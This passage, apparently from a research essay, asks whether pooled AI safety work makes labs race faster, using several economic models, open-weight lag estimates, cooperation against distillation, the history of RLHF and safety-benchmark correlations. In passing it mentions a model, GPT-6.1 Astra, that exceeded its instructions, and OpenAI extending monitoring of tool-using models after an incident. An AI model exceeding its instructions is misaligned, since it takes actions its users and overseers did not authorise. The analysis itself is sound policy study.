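If a lab releases every model as soon as it meets a fixed safety standard, a shared fix also lets the lab release the model earlier but leaves it about as risky as it would have been later. This is acceptable if somebody has chosen a sensible standard, but nobody chose the 63 percent in the game. It is the point at which neither lab wants to go further.

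### Three labs, a shared danger and a prize

Gan builds a more detailed model in which risk compensation is only partial. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research and keeps to that share for the whole takeoff period. Safety research gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. At any moment, the danger per month from a lab's work, before weighting it for the lab's share of the industry, is

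$$\lambda = (h + k\,v)\,e^{-S}$$

Here $h$ is the danger of using models at the current capability level, $v$ is the pace at which capability grows, and $k$ is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Both $h$ and $k$ rise with capability. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both dangers. In the calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later capability level to 36 percent of what it would have been.

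A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, half of the industry's value goes to one lab as a prize for commercial leadership, and arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning it. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

The labs' speed depends on the benefit of one more month of delay. If all three labs waited an extra month at a research share of 50 percent, safety knowledge would have longer to build up, reducing the total hazard over the whole period by 0.108. But dangerous models would also be around for a month longer, which would add back about 0.026. The net reduction is about 0.083, calculated from unrounded figures. A lab that waits alone achieves only its own third of this reduction.

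Waiting a month costs a lab 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because its income comes later, and another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. It is willing to wait only if the saving for the whole industry is at least three times its own cost:

$$3 \times (0.0025 + 0.025) \approx 0.083$$

The two sides match because Gan chose how sensitive the prize is to a head start so that racing labs would settle at 50 percent. If the three labs set a common speed, no lab would lose ground by waiting and each would count the whole reduction in danger, so they would accept a month's delay for a saving of only 0.0025.

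Gan then makes safety research more productive and keeps everything else the same. Pooling safety results is one way this could happen. For example, a lab that makes eight useful safety discoveries a year and gets two more from its rivals learns 25 percent faster.

Higher productivity has two opposing effects on the value of waiting. Each month of delay produces more knowledge, but the labs already have more knowledge, so less danger remains for that month to remove. At 50 percent research, the second effect is slightly larger, and a 10 percent rise in productivity lowers the value of a month by 2 percent. That value is then less than what the labs lose by waiting, so they put more computing power into capability research.

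The table shows Gan's results for different levels of productivity. The months come from putting each research share into Gan's formula for $T(x)$, the length of the takeoff period.

| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Research share chosen by racing labs | Takeoff period | Catastrophe risk if labs stayed at 50 percent | Catastrophe risk at the share they choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
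| 0.75 | 95% | 14.6 months | 86% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 16.9 months | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 15.6 months | 51% | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 14.6 months | 32% | 44% |

When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 61.3 percent. Research capacity then has to grow by a factor of 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/0.613) = 2.65, which takes 16.9 months and shortens the takeoff period by about 1.1 months. If the labs had kept their research share at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen from 75 to 63 percent. It falls to 66 percent instead, so faster racing cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. At the higher productivity levels in the table, it cancels 26 to 34 percent.

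At double the baseline productivity, the labs reach the maximum of 95 percent, since 5 percent always goes to safety. They give back a smaller share of the gain than at 1.5 times the baseline because they cannot speed up any further, like the labs at the limit of performance in the small game.

In the first row, where safety research is less productive than in the baseline, labs also race at the maximum speed, because they would learn too little by waiting to justify the delay. A rise in productivity from 0.75 to 1 therefore slows them down, from 14.6 months to 18, and the risk falls by more than it would if their speed stayed the same. So even within Gan's model, more productive safety research can lead to slower or faster development, depending on how productive it already is.

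Labs can speed up in response to better safety research even when they coordinate. If they set a common speed to maximise their joint payoff, a 25 percent rise in productivity would still lead them to raise their research share, from 0.06 to 0.22 percent. By the same formula, the takeoff period would then last about 58 months instead of 69. The risk would still fall, from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

Gan gets a similar response by making every lab devote more computing power to safety. If the safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs raise their capability research to the remaining 75 percent, and the takeoff period falls to about 15.8 months. Risk drops from 75 to 54 percent. The labs take all the extra computing power from customers, which doesn't reduce their payoff because the model leaves out customer income during the takeoff period. Real labs need this income to buy chips, so the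 model probably overstates how much they would speed up.

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the 50 percent research share to fit the value of a head start. The 1.1 months is therefore a result for one scenario, and labs could give back a quite different amount with other inputs. Gan reports the productivity test only for the scenario with a 75 percent risk.

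### When safety sets the pace

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. At every moment, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold.

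Firms that are level with each other and with the threshold can either race at speed 1, getting further ahead of safety, or pace at speed $g$, with no risk. Suppose a capability would take 12 months to reach at full speed. Pacing firms need 20 months if $g$ is 0.6, but only 15 if shared safety work raises $g$ to 0.8. The capability arrives five months earlier, and the risk is still zero because safety has advanced just as quickly.

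Whether firms pace depends on what they would gain by racing. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$ and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate $\beta$. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If the danger of racing exceeds this gain, both firms prefer to pace together. But a firm whose rival will race anyway compares the danger with $(1-g)\alpha$, because pacing would mean giving up some of its own growth while the rival's progress continued to hurt it. If the danger is between these two values, both racing and pacing are possible outcomes, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

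Both thresholds fall as $g$ rises, because racing is then not much faster than pacing. The next table uses $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, as in some of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. It also uses an invented danger of 0.45 per unit of time whenever capability is above the safety threshold.

| Speed of safety progress, $g$ | Pacing possible if danger is at least | Racing possible if danger is at most | Outcome at a danger of 0.45 | Time to a capability 12 months away at full speed |
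| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | racing | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | racing or pacing | 12 or 20 months |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | pacing | 15 months |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | pacing | 13.3 months |

Raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.8 delays the capability by three months because the firms stop racing. Raising it further to 0.9 brings the capability forward by almost two months because the firms are already pacing. If the firms race both before and after an increase, their speed doesn't change because they are already going as fast as they can. However, their capabilities pull ahead of safety more slowly, so they face less danger.

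Faster safety progress doesn't always end a race. In the table, the danger jumps to 0.45 as soon as the firms pass the threshold. If the danger instead rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. Racing firms then get ahead of safety so slowly that the danger stays low for a long time. Both firms may prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.

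### Why the models disagree

Gan finds that racing labs offset part of a safety gain by speeding up, while Fudenberg and Koh's racing firms offset none of it. This is largely because Gan's labs put half their computing power into capability research and can shift more to it from serving customers. Fudenberg and Koh's racing firms are already at full speed.

The models also differ on whether development can be completely safe. Fudenberg and Koh assume a definite threshold below which nothing can go wrong, so their firms can turn every safety advance into speed at no risk. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger but never removes it, so extra speed normally brings some extra risk. The evidence on real AI systems doesn't clearly favour either assumption. A lab can fix a particular fault, such as a gap in a test environment, but it can't easily tell whether others remain.

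The papers also differ on whether labs respond to one another. In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, so the prospect of setting off a race can keep both pacing. That deterrent is weaker if firms can hide their most capable AI models. Real labs do watch their rivals and adjust, although they see released products much more clearly than research in progress.

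Despite these differences, the models share a pattern. When safety research achieves little, labs race because waiting wouldn't help much. Better research can make waiting worthwhile, which slows them down. Once labs are holding back for safety, further improvements tend to speed them up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model that extra speed adds no risk, but in Gan's it cancels part of the safety gain.

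In August and September 2026, OpenAI seems to have been holding back rather than moving as fast as it could. It left its largest training run on hold and gave up a model it had planned to sell, so a useful safety result from a rival would probably have sped it up. But its pauses were short and partial, and Gangwar described it as releasing new models "at breakneck speed". Two months of one company's behaviour is also weak evidence about other labs, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have kept to its earlier safety standard if safety work had become easier.

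### Labs that don't use the shared methods

So far, every lab has benefited from better safety research. But most safety methods are optional, and a lab that cares little about risk may not use them. Such a lab also has little reason to go faster when the methods improve, because fear of an accident wasn't slowing it down. On this argument, shared safety work speeds up only the cautious labs.

The effect on capability progress depends on who is ahead. If a cautious lab leads, making safety easier directly causes the next capability to arrive sooner. If the reckless lab leads, it helps the cautious labs catch up but doesn't directly change when the next capability first arrives. The labs most likely to cause an accident also get no safer while the others speed up.

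One reply is that safety methods that use fewer resources attract less cautious labs. A lab that refuses to devote 20 percent of its inference computing power to monitoring may accept 2 percent. Such a lab was already going as fast as it could, so the method makes it safer without making it faster, which is the best case for sharing.

Some safety methods are also commercially useful. A technique that kept GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence but stopped it from exceeding its instructions would appeal to any company that sells AI agents, even one that worried little about catastrophe. Many labs would then adopt it, but every lab whose models had a similar fault could also release them sooner.

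A company's level of caution can also change. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and inference in which its models used tools. Afterwards, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability level. A lab that ignores a shared method may soon need it urgently, and having it ready would then shorten the pause.

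If only some labs speed up, their rivals may react. In Gan's model, when one lab goes slightly faster, the others speed up too if the prize for leadership is large compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and slow down if it is small. Gan's baseline happens to lie exactly on the boundary between these two cases, where a small change by one lab has no effect on the others.

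## What happens when sharing closes the gap between labs?

When two labs pool what they know, the lab that is behind usually learns more. In the earlier example, each training trick saves 10 percent of the computing power. Suppose now that the leader knows ten tricks and the follower seven, with six in common. If they swap everything, the follower gains four tricks and moves forward by about three and a half months, while the leader gains one and moves forward by less than a month.

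Capability progress depends on the best models, so the direct effect of this swap is under a month. But the leader has lost its lead of almost three months, and both labs may change how hard they work. Some economic models predict that they will speed up, while others predict that they will slow down once neither can stay ahead.

### Why close rivals may speed up

*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues, explains the main reason. Two firms with equally good products compete away most of their profits, so each gains a lot by getting ahead, which the paper calls escaping competition. In its data on British companies, the link between competition and patenting was stronger where firms were technologically close.

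In this model, a firm that is ahead does no research, because if it moved another step ahead, its rival could copy the previous step and the gap would stay the same. The frontier advances only while the firms are level, so helping the follower catch up starts it moving again. Leading AI labs do keep doing research while they are ahead, so the model exaggerates how much closing the gap would speed them up.

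Sharing can also increase the number of labs with a real chance of winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the danger rises. To see why this might happen, suppose each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. If one of two equally fast firms goes 10 percent faster, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of 5 percent. With five equally fast firms, the same increase raises its chance from 20 to 21.6 percent, a relative gain of 8 percent.

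When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward. Shared safety work that frees up staff and computing power at each lab is similar to a bigger budget, so it would probably have the same effect. When there are few firms, though, the extra resources can also make development safer.

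Gan gets a similar result for the number of labs without assuming a fixed pool of resources. Two racing labs get through the takeoff period in 27.7 months, three in 18 and four in 14.6. If sharing turned a distant fourth lab into a serious contender, the other three would speed up. This result assumes that the industry's total danger stays the same as labs join. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the pressure from the commercial prize is greatest with three labs, and a fourth might not make the others go faster.

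Shared methods may also make labs' models more alike. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can launch an AI system now or test it first and launch later. The firm that launches first keeps more than half of the later market if its system turns out to be safe. This head start matters only if the rival's system is also safe, because otherwise the rival has nothing to sell.

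In an invented example, each system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, testing catches every flaw, and the whole market is worth 1 per period. Launching now costs a firm 0.125 on average because the system might be unsafe. A firm that launches first keeps 70 percent of the later market instead of 50 percent.

If the two systems' flaws are unrelated, both are safe 49 percent of the time, and the head start is worth 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098. That is less than 0.125, so a firm will wait if its rival waits. If the systems are so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe, the head start is worth 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14. That is more than 0.125, so each firm launches at once, even if it expects the other to wait.

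Similarity can have the opposite effect when tests are poor. A firm can then learn more about its own system by watching a similar one in use, so it may let its rival launch first. Choi and colleagues find that too few firms may launch early in this case, even judged by the firms' joint profit. Their model concerns release dates, which affect capability progress only indirectly. It is also unclear how much more similar shared safety methods would make the labs' systems, which may already share many flaws.

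### When followers catch up too easily

A lab that expects its rival to catch up soon has less reason to get ahead. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues include this effect by letting the follower copy the leader at some rate even if it does no research. The table below uses a simple version of their model with two labs. A lab earns 1 per year while it is ahead and nothing otherwise, and research that produces $n$ advances a year costs $n^2/2$. If $h$ is the number of times per year that copying alone would close a gap, a lab that is level with its rival chooses

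$$n = \sqrt{h^2 + 2} - h$$

The frontier advances at a rate of $2n$ while the labs are level and stands still while one is ahead.

| Average time for copying alone to close a gap | Share of time the labs are level | Research by a level lab (no copying = 100) | Frontier advances per decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No copying | 17% | 100 | 4.9 |
| 12 months | 44% | 52 | 6.4 |
| 6 months | 69% | 32 | 6.2 |
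| 3 months | 89% | 17 | 4.3 |
| 1 month | 99% | 6 | 1.6 |

A little copying speeds up progress because the labs spend more time evenly matched. With faster copying, a lead is worth so little that they hardly try to get one. The point where more copying starts to slow progress depends on the invented profits and costs, so we can't tell from these figures which side of it the AI labs are on.

The slowdown comes from a standing promise to share. A one-off exchange leaves future leads worth as much as before.

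### What if labs published every capability finding?

Gan considers the extreme case of the standing promise, in which every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, so that all of them work from one shared frontier. Gan states in Proposition 3 that the labs would then slow to the common speed that maximises their joint payoff. In the calibration with three labs, the takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

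Once sharing closes the gap, a lab's research brings every lab's arrival forward equally. Its chance of winning the commercial prize therefore stays at one third whatever it does, so the prize no longer gives it a reason to go faster.

Next, Gan compares what a lab still gains from speed with the danger it adds. Let $z$ be the average share of computing power that the labs put into capability research. If one of three labs raises its own share by three points, $z$ rises by one point. The effect of a small increase in its own share on the logarithm of its payoff is

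$$\frac{1}{3}\Big[r\,\tau(z) - H'(z)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\tau(z)$ is the number of months saved per unit increase in $z$, and $H'(z)$ is the danger that the increase adds. The one third applies to both the benefit and the danger, so it doesn't change where they balance, and the lab stops at the same point as an industry that counts the whole danger.

Racing labs that keep their findings private wait another month only if doing so reduces the industry's total hazard by at least 0.083. With full publication, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, the same threshold as when the labs set a common speed. If the prize no longer depended on speed but the labs still worked separately, the threshold would be 0.0075 and the takeoff period would last 55 months, so most of the slowdown comes from removing the contest.

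Gan measures the shared research effort by the labs' average, so three labs that pool everything progress no faster than one lab working alone with the same share of its computing power in research. This leaves out the technical gain from pooling. If the labs' findings never overlapped and each lab kept putting half its computing power into research, the combined effort would be three times as large, and the takeoff period would last about 12.5 months by Gan's formula. Full publication could therefore shorten the period by a third if labs maintain their research, or nearly quadruple it if they cut back in response.

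A cut as large as Gan's seems unlikely. At the coordinated pace, labs put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, so a company outside the arrangement could easily overtake them. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the published findings.

In practice, labs would also publish their research after a delay, which would give the publishing lab a head start. In Gan's calibration, a three-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 38.5 percent. Labs would probably also keep some research private, which would give them another reason to race.

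Sharing only safety findings doesn't have the effect Gan describes. Each lab keeps its own capability frontier and can still get ahead of the others.

### Leaders that wait or share to avoid a race

A leader may also slow down because a rival is close enough to be worth waiting for. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower always races to catch up. In one equilibrium, the leader holds back while the follower catches up, and then both firms pace themselves to match safety progress. The longer the leader must wait, the more profit it gives up.

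Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which safety advances at half of full development speed. If the danger above the safety threshold is a constant 0.9, their equations imply that a leader at the threshold waits if its lead is less than about 0.29 units of capability and races if its lead is larger. One unit is what a firm gains in one unit of time at full speed. Sharing that cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 would therefore make the leader slow to half speed.

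This works only if the leader expects the follower to stop racing once it catches up. If the follower will always race, the leader in this example does better by racing too, even when its lead is just 0.1, so sharing doesn't change the leader's speed.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposes a deal between rival countries that keeps the gap open. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to develop them and get help with civilian nuclear energy. In the AI version, the follower stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

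Paying the follower to stay out of the race may not work. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it no longer needs to pay, and a follower paid in full at the start can race anyway. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the follower close enough to race again if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

When the stakes are high, the two sides may agree to share only if the gap between them is moderate. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both countries accept the deal if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the follower prefers to try to overtake. If it is three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning that it won't share.

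The deal removes one source of progress at the frontier. In the same example, a country that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery each period. If two countries are level and both do research, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. When the follower is far behind, its discoveries don't move the frontier, so its withdrawal slows progress only a little.

A frontier lab seems unlikely to accept the follower's side of this deal, since it would have to give up its main business. A government might accept it, or a smaller company that mostly wants good models to build products on. The deal also leaves the leader free to develop as fast as it likes. Stafford and Trager expect the deal to reduce accidents, because only one country experiments and the other receives technology that already works.

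### How far behind are the followers?

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and puts the gap at almost 10 months around December 2024 and between 2 and 3.5 months more recently. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026, using its own general index of capability.

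The gap may be somewhat larger in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that recent open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions or similar material, so followers may look closer to the leaders than they are. Comparisons of public models also miss the stronger models that closed labs haven't released.

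Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders without belonging to the leading American labs' safety arrangements. That suggests a follower can learn a great deal from public research and released products, including much of what it might learn from a safety exchange. But this is weak evidence about the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which their collaboration would close. If those labs are already nearly level, sharing can't add much pressure by bringing them closer together.

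### Cooperation that keeps followers behind

The labs also cooperate to stop followers from learning from them. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, were using it to help one another spot distillation by outsiders.

This cooperation seems to have been narrow. In testimony quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". They blamed antitrust concerns.

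Meserole also testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Neither statement shows how much of the narrowing came from distillation, since Chinese labs also do their own research.

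Useful information to share would include suspicious accounts, network addresses, patterns of use and coded fingerprints of prompts. None of this shows a lab how to build a better model, so sharing it would transfer almost no technical knowledge between the leaders. Any effect on their pace would come mainly through their incentives.

If followers take longer to copy a new model, the company that built it can charge more for it and has more reason to invest in the next one. In the table of two labs, lengthening the time to copy from three months to six raises the number of advances per decade from 4.3 to 6.2. But going from a one-year copying time to no copying at all lowers the number from 6.4 to 4.9, because a leader can relax. The leading American labs are less likely to relax, since they would still be competing with each other. So successful action against distillation would more likely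 speed them up than slow them down, though probably not by much while they know so little about how to counter distillation together.

The labs could also use a longer lead to spend more time on safety. Just Security describes a proposal for companies to offer powerful new models only to trusted partners at first. This would delay distillation only if all the companies with comparable models did it, because a follower needs access to just one of those models. The companies would earn less and collect less user data early on, which could slow later development, but they could keep using the models in their own research.

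The US Senate bill on AI threat information, introduced in July 2026, would go further and also protect agreements to delay the development of AI systems that pose certain security risks, as long as the companies notify the Justice Department first. Such a delay would directly slow capability progress.

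## Have shared safety methods made models more capable?

In the economic models, the size of the effect depends heavily on how much capabilities benefit from safety research. The standard example of such a benefit is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked on RLHF together for safety reasons, and companies later used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses RLHF as its example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

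### Training on people's choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards usually come from a formula. For many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write one, and a rough formula can teach a system to score well without doing what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) linked this problem to worries that AI systems' objectives might not match human values. Three of its six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind.

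Their method replaces the formula with human choices. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The system practises the task, and software records clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or marks them as equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The system then trains to get as much predicted reward as it can.

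If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the reward model predicts for the two clips, it puts the chance that a person prefers the first at

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If the first clip's predicted reward, $R_1$, is one point higher than the second's, $R_2$, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that the person will prefer the first clip. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. If the person picks the second clip, training lowers $R_1$ and raises $R_2$. People keep judging new clips as the system improves, which makes it harder for the system to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

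Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours of their time was enough to train systems on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback. On some tasks, human feedback worked better than the game's or simulator's real score, perhaps because it gave the system more guidance along the way.

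The basic approach already existed in academic work from 2012 and 2014. Christiano and colleagues' main contribution was to make it work with deep neural networks and much harder tasks. Other researchers already had the idea, so they might have scaled it up if Christiano and colleagues had not.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team then trained it to follow instructions. Forty contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored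 highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT's final training run used 1.6 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

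Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF improved the models' helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Their comparison measured which answers people preferred on typical customer requests, more than half of which involved open-ended writing or brainstorming. It didn't show that the small model could do everything the large one could. A hundredfold increase in a lab's computing power takes 40 months if it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, but the RLHF result doesn't justify entering 40 months as technical carry-over.

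RLHF lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI recovered much of it by mixing GPT-3's original kind of training into RLHF, although InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on several tests. But on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. It also answered questions about computer code more reliably, although GPT-3 could often answer them with careful prompting. Much of RLHF's early benefit therefore seems to have come from making existing abilities easier to use.

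In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with RLHF and built on a stronger model than the original GPT-3. It brought RLHF to a mass audience.

### RLHF in 2026

Training has changed a great deal since those events, as Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. In 2022 and 2023 the usual recipe was InstructGPT's sequence of demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning. In 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems central. The reward in this kind of training usually comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Some recipes in 2026 train many specialist models and merge them into one.

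RLHF is still one of several training stages, and it is most useful for qualities that a program can't easily check, such as tone and style. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers still use large amounts of it on models trained with checkable rewards. But recent gains in mathematics and coding probably come more from the checkable rewards, so the effect of RLHF in 2022 is a poor guide to what it adds today.

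OpenAI and DeepMind had published reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so rivals adopted it without needing a private agreement. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023 with several rounds of RLHF and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The same method could make a model more helpful or safer, depending on which answers human raters were asked to prefer.

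### Did RLHF speed up the race?

The best-known defence of RLHF is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, argues that more ambitious alignment techniques use the same ingredients, so researchers needed to get the simple version working first. He thinks RLHF had only a small effect on the speed of AI progress, because it wasn't yet very important to AI companies' income, imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted it eventually.

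A critic commenting on the post disagreed, arguing that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated the effect at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that the chat format, easy access and improvements in the underlying model mattered more. He argued that people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

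The two sides disagreed most about how good the substitutes for RLHF were. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and used full RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano saw comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter found the older model unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better. Neither observation shows how much RLHF itself contributed, because OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training at the same time.

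The InstructGPT results are more informative. Contractors preferred InstructGPT 73 percent of the time over a version trained only to imitate demonstrations, so imitation was a worse substitute than "nearly as well" suggests. But giving GPT-3 a prompt with a few examples cut InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85 to 71 percent. Simpler methods could evidently close part of the gap, at least on the requests OpenAI's customers were making.

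The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which they considered commercially unviable because it behaved so aggressively in early 2023. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, this would suggest that the substitutes for RLHF weren't good enough for a product. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess.

The two sides were closer than they had first seemed once they put numbers on the effect. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that this could bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He put the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. Under Gan's formula, a lab that puts 2 to 5 percent more computing power into research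 throughout the 18-month takeoff period would finish three to eight days sooner, a similar order of magnitude.

The critic thought that investment prompted by ChatGPT would speed up progress three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general intelligence. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. The critic also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than the investment alone would suggest. The critic raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after a report estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

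### What would have happened without the collaboration?

Christiano expected others to develop RLHF because the people most likely to do so were already moving toward it. He thought John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman had safety motives too, and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him that it removed a commercial bottleneck.

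Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it achieved nothing. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. That applies to the harms as well as the benefits. If the researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, both safety research and commercial development got an extra year's use of it, so a defender who counts the safety benefit has to count the commercial acceleration too.

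These estimates concern RLHF or ChatGPT as a whole, but net acceleration includes only what changed because OpenAI and DeepMind worked together. Suppose their joint work produced the 2017 paper six months sooner than either lab could have alone (an invented figure). ChatGPT would then have arrived six months sooner only if every later step had been held up by the one before.

The RLHF paper seems unlikely to have brought ChatGPT forward by much. Christiano recalls that an early attempt to apply RLHF to language models in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up, and GPT-3 didn't exist until 2020. If the paper had come out six months later, there would probably still have been time to develop the method before a strong enough language model was available. If so, ChatGPT's larger effects on investment and competition would have occurred at about the same time anyway, and mostly can't be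 attributed to the paper's timing.

Jan Leike, a DeepMind author of the 2017 paper, later moved to OpenAI and helped lead the team that built InstructGPT. If the joint project influenced his move, it may have helped OpenAI in ways beyond the published paper. Even so, the case that RLHF sped up capabilities is much stronger than the case that the collaboration did.

### Do safety tests measure capability?

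Outside RLHF, the most direct evidence on how safety and capability relate comes from benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable models. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

The researchers scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, then combined the results into a single capability score, using an average that gave more weight to the tests that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and −100 percent means it is reversed.

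| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving conversational answers that people would like (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI (GPQA) | 78% |
| Fair treatment in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
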